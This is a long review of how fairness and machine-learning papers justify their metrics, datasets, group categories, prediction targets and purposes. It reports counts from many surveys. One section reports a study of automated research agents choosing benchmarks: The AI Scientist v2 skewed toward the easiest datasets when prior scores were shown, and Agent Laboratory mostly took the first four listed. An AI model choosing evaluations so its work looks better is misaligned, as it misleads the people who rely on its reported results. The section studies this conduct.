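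Clinical fairness papers also choose from a narrow range of metrics. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, examined 467 papers and found that 435 (93.1%) measured fairness between groups. Of these, 346 compared performance measures such as the true positive rate, and 134 compared the rates of positive predictions. Only 14 considered calibration, although doctors often act on risk scores. Liu and colleagues did not record the reasons for these choices.

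Liu and colleagues found that clinicians took part in 33 papers (7.1%). That is far above the 0.6% that Putman and colleagues found, but the two reviews used different criteria. Liu and colleagues counted clinicians who checked a model's outputs, joined experiments on decision support or gave feedback to refine a system. Putman and colleagues counted only people who helped with the fairness analysis or were consulted about it. Clinicians are among the people who apply medical algorithms, so the higher figure doesn't measure whether anyone consulted patients.

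Many researchers who build medical prediction models don't use a fairness metric at all. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers from high-impact journals, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, and found that none used one. The team had expected the COVID-19 papers to use fairness metrics more often, because that research began after the metrics were well established.

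The count of zero depends partly on what counts as a fairness metric. Rountree and colleagues did not count comparisons of a model's performance between groups, such as its AUROC for women and men, though they note that papers made these comparisons fairly often. Matos and colleagues do count them, and recommend them among others, so under their definition the share in these 45 papers would be above zero. The sample is also deliberately narrow, with only influential papers on two diseases. When the team searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for "fairness" and "risk prediction" in January 2025, they found five papers that made fairness metrics a core part of their evaluation. All five defined their sensitive attributes clearly and acknowledged that no model can satisfy every metric at once.

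The 45 papers show a gap in Putman and colleagues' percentages, which cover only authors who had already taken up bias or fairness and so describe how well people justify a metric once they have one. If most modellers use no fairness metric, the share of all medical prediction models with a justified one must be much lower than 4.8%.

*Fair Enough* (Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) examined how software engineering researchers select fairness metrics, after peer reviewers challenged the validity of the metrics in another of the team's papers. The team could not find a principled argument in the literature for why a paper must, or need not, report any given metric. Of the 60 recent papers they reviewed, 13 used more than five metrics. They did not count how many papers justified their metrics, but their findings help explain why so few do. Authors who want to cite an argument for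 their metric may not find one, and the team's experiments showed that the available metrics often disagree.

### Language models

The surveys above mostly concern systems that make predictions about people. Researchers test chatbots and other language models differently, often with prompts or sentences meant to reveal stereotypes. No review from 2025 or 2026 appears to have coded the reasons authors give for choosing these tests, so there is no figure for language models to compare with the 4.8%. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias tests on ten leading models and found that the tests ranked the models differently, so the choice matters here too.

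The nearest count concerns how papers define bias. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, cites a 2020 survey by Blodgett and colleagues of 146 papers on bias in language technology, which found that researchers used the word "bias" inconsistently. A paper can hardly show that a test measures bias if it hasn't settled what bias means. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* argues that evaluators start with a broad aim, such as avoiding unfair treatment, and go straight to a scoring procedure. They do not first specify what the harm is, which characteristics should make no difference to it, and which differences between people would justify unequal results. The paper shows how this happens through a close analysis of three metrics, but it doesn't measure how often.

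People who test language models at work seem to apply a stricter standard than most of the papers that Putman and colleagues surveyed. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners, most of them at technology companies, whose job includes checking whether such systems demean or stereotype social groups. All 12 had rejected a public test because they doubted, for example, that it measured the right thing or suited their system. One found that many samples in a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. No more than one or two of the 12 used any given public test, and many built their own tests from company data.

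Harvey and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and had a low response rate, and they warn against using the interviews to estimate how common these problems are. Still, a justification at step 3 or 4 would answer the practitioners' questions. A popular test was of little use to them if it did not fit the system they had to check.

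## How often do papers justify their datasets?

The most direct counts of how often papers justify their datasets come from research on recommender systems, which suggest films, products or places based on people's past choices. At the field's main conference in 2024, eight of the 58 full papers (14%) explained why their datasets suited their experiments. Most of these papers are not about fairness. Surveys of fairness research have counted which datasets papers use rather than why they chose them, and show that three old datasets dominate.

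### Counts from recommender-system research

Researchers usually test recommender algorithms offline. They take a record of past behaviour, hide part of it, and check how well each algorithm predicts the hidden part. The record therefore determines which people, items and habits the test covers.

*Informed Dataset Selection with 'Algorithm Performance Spaces'* (Beel, Wegmeth and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the 41 full papers from the 2023 ACM Conference on Recommender Systems (RecSys) that tested algorithms offline, and found that none justified its datasets in detail. *APS Explorer* (Vente, Heep and colleagues, 2025) surveyed every full paper from RecSys 2024.

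| Reason for the datasets | Step on the scale | RecSys 2023 (41 papers) | RecSys 2024 (58 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why they suit the experiment | 3 or 4 | 0 | 8 (14%) |
| Names the subject area or task | 2 or 3 | 13 (32%) | No such category |
| Calls them "real-world" or public | 2 | 10 (24%) | 41 (71%) |
| Calls them benchmarks, widely used or popular | 2 | 18 (44%) | 9 (16%) |

Of the 41 papers in the third row for 2024, 29 called their datasets "real-world" and 12 pointed to public availability. In both years the categories add up to the whole sample, so each paper went into exactly one category and every paper gave some reason. Vente and colleagues write that 86% of papers offered no explanation, meaning that these papers went no further than appealing to prior use, step 2 on the four-step scale.

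The table is not good evidence of progress from 0% to 14%. A paper that uses news data because it studies news recommendation has given a reason specific to its use, though a thin one. If those 13 papers count as step 3, the share for 2023 is 32%. Some of the eight papers from 2024 may have given similar reasons. The other rows also change too much for a single year. Appeals to popularity fall from 44% to 16%, while "real-world" and public rise from 24% to 71%. Many authors probably call a dataset a popular, public, real-world benchmark, and the two teams may have classified such papers differently.

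The two counts are not independent, because Joeran Beel of the University of Siegen is an author of both. Each count takes up one paragraph in a short paper that goes on to propose a way of choosing datasets, and neither paragraph gives coding rules or a figure for agreement between coders. Beel and colleagues write that their own earlier papers also failed to justify their datasets thoroughly.

Beel and colleagues accept that popularity or public access can be a merit, but not that it should be the only reason for choosing a dataset. They argue that recommender research has no true benchmark datasets, so calling a dataset a "benchmark" means little more than that others have used it. "Real-world" is also a weaker justification than it sounds. They cite research on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, which found that nearly half of the users entered all their ratings within a day. The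 users were real, but rating remembered films in a day is a poor model of how someone uses a film service over several years.

Authors may leave out reasons because nobody asks for them. *Algorithm Performance Spaces for Strategic Dataset Selection* (2025) cites a 2021 analysis by Cremonesi and Jannach, who observed that the research community considers it "acceptable" to choose datasets without rigorous justification. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 517 papers, adds that data selection has received comparatively little systematic study. *FINALLY* (Owie, 2026), a bachelor's thesis that Beel supervised, notes that authors may have had valid reasons they did not report.

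The 58 RecSys 2024 papers are a useful comparison for fairness research because both their datasets and their reasons for choosing them have been counted. Amazon product data appear in 22 papers, MovieLens in 20, Yelp reviews in nine and Gowalla, a record of places people visited, in seven. An earlier count by Beel and Brunel found similar shares, with MovieLens at 40%, Amazon at 35% and Yelp at 13%. In recommender-systems research, heavy use of a few datasets goes together with a lack of specific reasons for choosing them. Dataset use in fairness research is at least as concentrated.

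### What Adult, COMPAS and German Credit contain

Three datasets recur throughout fairness research. Their sizes, dates and prediction targets below come from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021), and their purposes from *Tackling Documentation Debt* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022).

| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
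| People | 48,842 | 7,214 | 1,000 |
| Who they are | US workers in 1994 census data | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | Borrowers from a bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 |
| What a classifier predicts | Income above $50,000 | A new offence within two years | Whether the borrower pays every instalment on time |
| Usual sensitive attributes | Sex, race, age | Race, sex | Sex, age |
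| Original purpose | To compare learning algorithms | To audit the COMPAS tool for racial bias | To study computer-assisted lending |

Of the three datasets, only Adult has a prediction task with no obvious user. A lender needs to know who will repay, and a judge may want to know who will reoffend, but few people need to guess from census answers whether somebody earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived and the threshold arbitrary and high. About a quarter of the people in the dataset earned more than that.

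The name COMPAS refers both to the risk-scoring tool and to the file of court records that ProPublica compiled to audit it. ProPublica drew the records from several sources, which introduced clerical errors and mismatches, so researchers must clean the file before using it. There is no full standard for cleaning it. Le Quy and colleagues list 6,172 people after cleaning, while Chouldechova's analysis used 6,150.

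The German Credit dataset includes only people whose loans the bank approved. Its creators also oversampled bad loans, which make up 30% of the file, a larger share than the bank really had.

According to Fabris and colleagues, the three datasets are attractive for testing fairness because they all come from real human processes, record sensitive attributes, and have the unequal base rates that bring fairness metrics into conflict.

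### How dominant the three datasets are

Fabris and colleagues went through seven major conferences and more than twenty workshops from 2014 to June 2021 and kept articles with a fairness-related word in the title, such as "equity" or "disparate". After they removed articles that used the words in another sense, 558 remained. These articles used more than 200 datasets. Over 100 of the datasets appeared only once, and just nine appeared in ten or more articles. (The longer version of the survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), has the same counts, so it is not separate evidence.)

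*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort and colleagues, 2022) reviews a narrower literature, papers on methods for making classifiers fairer. Of the 341 publications, 324 included experiments. The most recent of the three reviews, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), covers research on fairness in software.

| Dataset | Fabris and colleagues, 558 articles | Hort and colleagues, 324 papers with experiments | *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, number of studies |
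|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 118 (21%) | 249 (77%) | 48 |
| COMPAS | 81 (15%) | 166 (51%) | 30 |
| German Credit | 35 (6%) | 97 (30%) | 37 |

The gap between 21% and 77% comes from what each team included. Fabris and colleagues covered fairness research as a whole, including articles on images, language, maps and social networks, for which a census table like Adult is useless. Hort and colleagues counted only classifier experiments in papers that propose fixes, where Adult is the standard test.

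Papers in Hort and colleagues' sample used 2.7 datasets on average. The most common number was two, and 90% of papers used four or fewer. Adult, COMPAS and German Credit therefore account for well over half of all dataset uses in the sample. Of the 81 non-synthetic datasets, 48 appeared in only one paper each, which makes methods tested on them hard to compare with others.

*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* suggests that Adult and German Credit may be popular because researchers are interested in financial and socioeconomic problems. That is possible, but the counts would be the same if software researchers had no special interest in finance and simply used the datasets everyone else used.

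### Does concentration show that the choice was a default?

Counting how often papers use a dataset doesn't show whether researchers chose it deliberately or by default. A researcher studying pretrial risk scores in Florida has an obvious reason to use the COMPAS file. One who needs some data to test a new clustering algorithm lacks that reason, but both uses count equally.

Many researchers also have respectable reasons to use the same dataset. Hort and colleagues advise authors to consider at least Adult and COMPAS because this allows a simple comparison with existing work, though they report criticism of both datasets in the same paragraph. Fabris and colleagues add that using a familiar dataset is a sign that researchers did not make up data to fit their algorithm.

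Availability also limits the choice of dataset. A fairness test needs records that include both an outcome and a sensitive attribute, and privacy rules keep many such records closed. Fabris and colleagues note that some of the datasets used only once are not publicly available. Fairness toolkits influence the choice too, because researchers can load the included datasets with almost no effort. According to the comparison by Simson and colleagues, the popular toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 include six and eight datasets, respectively.

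One sign that researchers choose datasets by default is that they use the same few for a wide range of problems. Fabris and colleagues list the three most used datasets for each of 38 research tasks and settings, and 16 of the lists include at least one of Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. Researchers use Adult, which contains data on the 1994 incomes of American workers, to study classification, grouping similar people, detecting outliers and summarising data. Nothing about that data makes it suitable for all of these problems. A general method may not need data from any particular setting, but then researchers are choosing the dataset for convenience.

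The stronger evidence concerns a mistake in German Credit. The original documentation suggested that a column combining marital status and sex could be used to tell women from men. But one of its values covers single men as well as women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover the applicants' sex. Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019. Fabris and colleagues cite eight papers that used sex in this file as a sensitive attribute, and found that the practice continued for years after the correction. A survey by Le Quy and colleagues, meant to help researchers choose suitable datasets, still lists sex among the file's protected attributes.

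No context could justify measuring fairness between women and men on data that do not identify them. Researchers who did so after 2019 had evidently not checked the data against the current documentation, and had probably relied on earlier papers that did the same. These eight examples show that some fairness researchers choose datasets by default, but they cannot show how often.

Simson and colleagues go further and describe the datasets in fairness research as "often arbitrarily chosen". They cite three works, which criticise Adult, COMPAS and German Credit respectively. Those works document problems with the datasets but do not count how often papers justify using them, so the statement is an impression, like Chien and colleagues' remark that authors rarely justify their choices.

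### Benchmarks for language models

Tests of language models use other datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, found 137 candidates and kept the 16 that met their criteria, although they mention 24 benchmarks in their abstract. Most of the available datasets are in English only. Zhang and colleagues did not record why researchers pick one dataset over another, but they explain that a suitable one is hard to pick because the datasets vary in what they test and how, and it is often unclear which biases a given dataset contains.

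The choice of dataset also determines much of what "fairness" means in a study. WinoBias uses sentences about people in various occupations to test whether a model links a pronoun such as "her" to the stereotypical job. BBQ asks questions about nine kinds of social group, some with too little context to answer, and checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. Other datasets supply the start of a sentence and examine how the model completes it. A model could do well on pronouns and badly on open-ended writing. For language models, the dataset therefore helps define fairness, as the metric does for classifiers, and the choice needs an equally good justification.

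Zhang and colleagues required each dataset to have full documentation, a clear account of how its creators built it, and practical relevance shown by citations or real deployments. Using citations is a sensible way to find datasets that matter to the field, but it favors those that are already popular, and a researcher who picks from the resulting list inherits some of that preference.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of how researchers select test material for language models, covers all subjects, not only fairness. It examines the construct validity of benchmarks, meaning whether they measure what they are meant to measure. A keyword search reduced 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A language model screened out most of these, and 29 expert reviewers settled on 445, each of which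 introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

The reviewers coded how the creators of each benchmark selected its questions or tasks. Many benchmarks combined several approaches, so the shares overlap:

- 55.2% used at least some targeted sampling, in which the creators define the range of possible tasks and deliberately pick from it.
- 46.2% filtered a larger collection by stated rules.
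- 17.1% picked at random from a defined range.
- 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking data that were readily accessible, and another 27.0% did so in part.

By the last two figures, 39.3% of the benchmarks relied on convenience for some or all of their material. Elsewhere, Bean and colleagues give the total as 27.0%, which could be the correct figure. Reuse is common, with 42.6% of the benchmarks using data from existing benchmarks and 7.7% taking all their material from another benchmark.

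A sampling method does not itself justify a dataset, but targeted sampling requires a team to describe the full range of tasks, which is most of what a context-specific justification needs. Convenience sampling requires no such description. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics benchmark built from an exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so the results do not predict how a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

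Bean and colleagues also found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark was valid. This is far above the 14% for datasets at RecSys 2024 and the 4.8% for metrics in the survey by Putman and colleagues, but the figures are not directly comparable. The 445 articles present their own benchmarks, and defending the benchmark is a large part of such an article's purpose, while the RecSys papers mostly borrowed datasets to test something else. None of the 445 articles simply runs a new model on an existing fairness benchmark.

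The standard was also lower. Examples of evidence include using real programming tasks and authors "suggesting that their designs better captured user intents". On the four-step scale, a suggestion counts as an argument (step 3), and using real tasks could be either evidence or a bare appeal to "real-world" data. The 53.4% is best treated as a generous estimate of the share at step 3 or above.

Unlike most of the counts in this field, this one comes with a measure of agreement. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their average agreement across 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger scale, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For a yes-or-no question the formula is

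κ = (share of matching answers − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5)

so 0.524 corresponds to the same answer in about 76% of cases. Trained specialists with a shared codebook thus disagreed on roughly one question in four. The figure is an average, and agreement on the question about validity evidence may have been better or worse.

Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the 445 articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested. Benchmarks for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, often have this problem, for example when they measure "harmlessness". Fairness benchmarks may do worse than the average for all 445 articles, since "fairness" is at least as contested.

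### When an AI system chooses the benchmark

Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from the idea to the written paper, including choosing the datasets. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether two such systems choose datasets well. The experiment did not involve fairness, but the experimenters could control what the systems knew when they chose, which is impossible in a survey of published papers.

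The researchers invented a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data, in which a classifier has to work out a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. They built 20 datasets for it, in five levels of difficulty from easy to extreme. Each dataset had a meaningless five-letter name, so that fame could not influence the choice, and the order of the list changed at random in every run. The system had to pick four of the datasets to evaluate its own method. In one condition it saw the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets, and in the other it saw no scores.

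Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems, explicitly chose its datasets in 945 of 1,000 runs with the scores visible. It took the first four datasets on the list in 779 of these (82.4%). Without the scores, the share was 79.6%. A system choosing four of the 20 datasets at random would take the first four once in 4,845 runs on average.

Luo and colleagues had the AI Scientist v2 write 1,000 research plans in each condition, and only about a third named specific datasets, although the instructions asked for this. When it could not see previous scores, its choices were spread almost evenly over the five difficulty levels, with 18.0% in the easiest. When it could see them, 47.1% came from the easiest level. A paper built on such a plan would tend to report high accuracy on easy data.

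With coded names and no scores, Agent Laboratory had no basis for a reasoned choice, and because the list was in random order, taking the first four was the same as choosing at random. This makes its result less damning. The comparison with visible scores is more telling, because a careful researcher could have used them to cover a range of difficulty. Agent Laboratory ignored the scores, and The AI Scientist v2 used them in a way that favoured easy tests. Newer models have since overtaken the ones both systems ran on, so the percentages may not hold for current systems.

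Luo and colleagues also had a language model audit the finished research for bad benchmark selection and three other faults. It judged 51% of cases correctly from the final paper alone and 74% with the system's logs and code. Counts of the reasons given in human research have a similar limit, because the coders at RecSys and in Putman and colleagues' survey also worked only from the published papers.

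## How often do papers justify how they frame the problem?

Of 24 fairness papers that sorted people into named racial groups, nine gave a reason for the groups they used. This is the most direct count of how often researchers justify a framing, but it covers only one of the three decisions involved: which groups to compare, what the system should predict, and why the task is worth doing. For the hospital's care programme, the decisions might be to compare Black and white patients, to predict medical costs, and to give extra care to selected patients instead of opening another clinic. A paper could justify one of these decisions carefully and take the other two for granted.

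### Which groups are compared

*Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) argues that racial categories are unstable social constructions whose meaning has changed with American politics since the late nineteenth century. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), Hanna, Denton and colleagues object that fairness research treats race as a fixed attribute of a person, which plays down the role of institutions in racial inequality. If these arguments are right, papers need to justify their choice of racial categories as much as their choice of metric.

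Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, checked how often papers justify the racial categories they use. They took papers from the 2018 to 2020 FAccT proceedings that mentioned race and had a word such as "fair", "bias" or "disparate" in the abstract. They dropped five extended abstracts, which have little room for explanations, leaving 60 papers. In 24 of these, race is only a passing example or a concept under discussion. The other 36 formalise race, meaning that they build racial groups into their analysis. Of those 36, 24 name specific categories and 12 let users of the method choose the groups.

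The 24 papers used 14 different schemes for classifying people by race. Eleven compared Black with white people, three compared white with non-white people, and two compared Black with non-Black people. Eight used more than two racial groups, and two used skin tone as a stand-in for race. Some papers appear in more than one of these counts, but at least 14 of the 24 used only two racial groups. None used the exact categories of the US census. Four papers used several schemes, and only one of them explained why.

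Dividing people into two groups requires decisions that papers seldom disclose. Only three of the 24 papers stated how they classified people of more than one race. One put them in a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one left them out.

Merging groups can also hide a gap between them. Suppose the care programme finds 80% of the white patients who need care, 95% of the Asian patients and 65% of the Black patients. If the hospital has equal numbers of Asian and Black patients in need, a comparison of white with non-white patients shows a true positive rate of 80% for both groups, and the 30-point gap between Asian and Black patients doesn't appear.

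Abdu and colleagues found that 13 of the 60 papers (21.7%) gave some reason for their racial categories. That share is low partly because 24 of the papers had no categories to justify. Among the 24 that named specific categories, the share was 37.5%. The 13 papers gave 20 reasons in all, of five kinds:

| Kind of reason | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the context | 5 | The categories reflect racial divisions in the US, where the study takes place |
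| Prior scientific work | 4 | Dermatologists use the same six-point scale of skin types |
| Data availability | 4 | A city attorney's office records race and ethnicity in one field |
| Technical limits | 4 | Some algorithms accept only two groups |
| Epistemic concerns, such as reliability | 3 | Different coders can apply the categories consistently |

Only the first kind of reason is clearly about whether the categories suit the use, as steps 3 and 4 of the four-step scale require. At most five of the 24 papers (21%) reached step 3 or 4. Prior work and data availability usually belong at step 2, though one paper about court records had first checked which racial categories the courts applied most consistently, which is evidence. Technical limits explain why an author used two groups but don't show that two groups are enough.

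The examples also show how a choice first made for a specific reason can become a convention. Buolamwini and Gebru, who tested commercial face-analysis systems, chose skin type partly because default camera settings are calibrated for lighter skin. Yang and colleagues later used skin colour in another study of images and cited Buolamwini and Gebru as prior work. The later choice may be just as good, since cameras work the same way in both studies, but its justification is at step 2 rather than step 3.

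The first author did all the coding, and there is no figure for agreement with a second coder. With 24 papers, each one moves the share by about four points, so 37.5% could easily have been 30% or 45%. The sample also ends in 2020, and Abdu and colleagues observe that FAccT has since become more self-critical. There appears to be no later count of how often papers give reasons for their racial categories. Chien and colleagues found that 89.7% of papers left their group labels undefined, which suggests that the habit of leaving categories unexplained lasted at least until 2022. *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness* (Mickel, 2024) proposes a remedy called CIRCSheets, in which the developers of a dataset or model record why they chose its racial categories and what they assumed when assigning people to them.

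A more recent review, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, covers 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published since 2014 by FAccT, NeurIPS, the AI association AAAI and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Of these, 151 studied gender, and 138 of the 151 considered only men and women. Of those 138 papers, 114 mentioned this as a limitation, often explaining that the available datasets had labels for only two genders.

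Such an explanation makes clear where the results stop applying, which is more than most papers on race did. But it is still a reason of convenience. It explains why non-binary people are missing from the data without showing that a test on men and women reveals anything about how the system treats non-binary people.

### Moving a method from one attribute to another

Some authors in the same review explained that they studied gender because labelled data were plentiful and they regarded it as a convenient example whose lessons might extend to other kinds of bias. *Identities are not Interchangeable* (Wang, 2025) examines whether they do. Fairness papers often introduce a variable A for the protected attribute, add "e.g., race or gender" in brackets, and never mention the attribute again. The mathematics works for any A, but Wang argues that racism, sexism, ageism and ableism differ in ways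 that matter, so researchers should explicitly justify applying a method built for one attribute to another.

The clearest case is a well-known test of stereotypes in language models. Its creators started with 16 stereotypes documented in earlier research, such as that women do not belong in science and engineering and that Asians are bad drivers. They turned each one into a template and applied it to every stereotyped group to get a much larger dataset. The test therefore includes "Asians should not be in the STEM fields" as a stereotype, although the common stereotype of Asians is close to the opposite. A model that rejects this sentence may have learned the real stereotype, but the test would count the rejection as a sign of fairness.

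Another popular test compares how models treat people over and under 60 in decisions ranging from loans to dating. US law protects workers from age discrimination starting at 40, so a lower cut-off would fit hiring better. Few people would object to someone considering age or gender when choosing whom to date, so a gap in a model's answers that would be wrong in another scenario can be harmless there.

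Some of the differences between race and gender are legal. When an American government body uses race in a decision, courts apply their strictest standard of review, strict scrutiny, but they apply a more lenient one for gender. An algorithm that adjusts its scores by group might therefore survive a legal challenge if the groups are men and women but fail if they are Black and white people. Other differences are social. Psychologists have long measured racial prejudice by asking people whether they would marry someone of another race, but asking a heterosexual man whether he would marry a woman doesn't measure his prejudice against women.

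Wang wants a reason each time a method is applied to a new attribute, but accepts that many methods transfer well and does not want a separate one for every attribute. Measures of pay gaps, for example, work for race and gender, and they can be extended to disability because lower pay for the same work harms any group. Extending them could also draw attention to a group that researchers have neglected. Ease matters too, because companies may measure a disparity only if they can add the measure to a system they already have.

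Requiring researchers to justify which attributes they analyze could also reduce their work. Computer scientists worry that if every attribute and combination of attributes needs its own analysis, the number of groups will explode. Wang replies that this happens only without context to narrow the choice, and gives the example of a chatbot that teaches algebra. For gender, a researcher might check that the chatbot's replies stay the same when the student's gender changes. The same check for race could be a mistake, because research on mathematics teaching has found that word problems suited to students' culture and language can help them learn. For age, the chatbot should keep its content suitable for adolescents without talking down to adults. Learning ability is probably the most relevant attribute, and marital status can be left out.

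The argument has some experimental support. Wang cites studies in which hate speech detectors worked better when researchers built them for a specific group or attribute, and a comparison of 19 methods for handling shifts in data whose results varied by attribute. Wang calls the habit pervasive but doesn't count how often it occurs, relying instead on prominent examples and two large surveys of the field that classify methods without considering the attribute. The FAccT papers provide a partial measure, since 12 of the 36 that formalised race left their racial groups open. An open variable only suggests that the method could be transferred, though, and some authors who use gender as an example explicitly leave other attributes to future work.

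### What the system predicts

No survey appears to have categorised the reasons fairness papers give for choosing their prediction target. This choice can determine the result. In a study of a US care programme, changing the target changed who the system would select. The closest evidence comes from research on language, where the equivalent choice is which behaviour of a system to measure.

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed all 146 papers they could find, up to May 2020, on bias in systems that process written text. They recorded which harms each paper gave as its motive and which harms its technique measured or reduced. These included allocational harms, where a system distributes jobs, credit or other opportunities unfairly, and representational harms, where a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or ignores its existence.

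| What the paper concerns | Papers with this motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harms | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with features of language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

A paper can appear in several rows, and the table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks. The gap is widest in the first row, where 30 papers (21%) cited harms such as unfair hiring but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce harms of that kind. A typical paper might warn that a biased résumé filter could reject women, and then measure how close the word "woman" lies to "nurse" in an embedding, a map that places words with similar uses near each other. It wouldn't test whether a shorter distance leads to fewer job offers.

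Few researchers can observe a company's hiring system, while embeddings are free to download and feed into many other systems. Studying the component they can access is reasonable if they state how it is supposed to affect the outcome. Blodgett and colleagues offer a simpler solution, which is to treat stereotyping as a harm in its own right. A paper would then measure the harm that motivates it, and would not need to cite hiring to show why the work matters.

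They also found that nearly all the papers looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked for it in the data, but few examined how researchers had defined the task. One exception was a study of hate-speech detection by Sap and colleagues, who asked people to label tweets as offensive or not. People who were told about possible differences in dialect were significantly less likely to label tweets with features of African-American English as offensive. A detector trained on such labels predicts the annotators' judgement, which depends on their instructions. If a paper compares the detector's error rates across dialects without discussing the labels, it hasn't justified what the detector is predicting, even if it justifies its metric well.

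### Why the task is worth doing

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) has the best-known figures on how papers justify their purpose, though it covers machine learning in general. The researchers took the 100 most cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of ICML and NeurIPS. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and graded how it connected its work to a need in society.

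| Connection to a societal need | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions no societal need | 68% |
| States a need but does not justify the connection | 17% |
| Justifies the connection to some extent | 11% |
| Justifies the connection rigorously | 4% |

The frequently quoted 15% combines the last two rows. A paper counted as rigorous, the top grade, if it discussed its link to society in as much detail as papers usually discuss technical matters, even if the coders found the discussion unconvincing. Pairs of coders graded 40 of the papers and agreed substantially, scoring 0.60 for societal need and 0.79 for negative impact, where 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the count better checked than most in this field. Only two papers mentioned any possible negative effect of their work.

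The 15% figure should not be applied to fairness research. Heavily cited papers at these conferences tend to offer general techniques, and a paper on speeding up the training of any model has little reason to discuss a particular need, whereas fairness papers name a social problem almost by definition. A more useful comparison is among the 32 papers that did mention a need, of which 17 left their connection to it unexplained and four explained it rigorously. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane's doctoral thesis, adds that papers that mention real-world uses do so mostly in the introduction and rarely return to them.

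The papers' stated values suggest why. Birhane and colleagues found that 96% of the papers presented performance as a merit, 89% generalisation and 88% building on past work. An author who wants to please reviewers with these priorities will prefer a method that works for any attribute, tested on data that earlier papers used. Citing prior use then helps the author, and a reason specific to one hospital or country may look like a weakness.

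Researchers disagree about whether general research needs a social justification. Many think their job is to build accurate, general methods, and leave the consequences to those who apply them. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) disagree in *Dead Zone of Accountability*. They argue that claims of social benefit help researchers win funding and influence, so researchers should have to defend them as they defend technical claims. They include theoretical work, which in their view makes such claims implicitly. Their argument is strongest for papers that state a benefit, like the 17 that named a need without justifying it further. It is harder to see what social claim researchers would have to defend when they publish a proof about optimisation. Kou, Calacci and Lin name one venue where authors usually provide more than benchmark scores, a long-running conference on deployed applications of AI.

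In a newer and much larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) searched 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values, including societal implications. Seven of the ten became more common in the abstracts of AI subfields over the decade. The study does not update the 15% because it does not report how many abstracts mention society. Its classifiers also rely on lists of words, which can detect that an author mentions a benefit but not whether the paper supports it. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic methods, including keyword searches, and found that they favour values that are easy to spot and miss subtler ones.

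In the same survey of 146 language papers on fairness, Blodgett and colleagues found that 16% gave a vague motive or none, and that 32% had no apparent ethical concern. Papers in the second group were often concerned with performance instead. One paper on translation, for example, objected to having too many masculine forms in the training data because they led to errors. Even papers with a clear ethical motive often failed to explain which behaviour was harmful, to whom and why. "Racial bias" could mean that a system placed African American names near unpleasant words or that it rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive, although these are different problems that affect different people.

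Two reviews from 2025 revisit the question. One of them, *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, found that 155 of 189 papers (82%) had no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical one. Of these, 94 defined it only by a formula or a score, and 61 gave examples instead of a definition. Three papers explicitly followed the advice of Blodgett and colleagues to define the term. The review cannot show whether practice has improved since 2020, because its figures are inconsistent. Its abstract places 94 of the 155 papers in the last five years, but its introduction gives 74 of 136. Only 20 of the 189 papers (10.6%) recommended how to use their findings in a real system.

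Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reports better results than the larger review for 20 papers on cultural bias, all published that year. Fifteen defined bias concretely, nine gave clear ethical reasoning, and eight clearly identified the people who use the system or are directly affected by it. The results differ partly because the larger review did not count a formula or a score as a definition. If it had counted the 94 papers with one, the share of its papers without a definition would have fallen from 82% to 32%, close to Bhandari's 25%.

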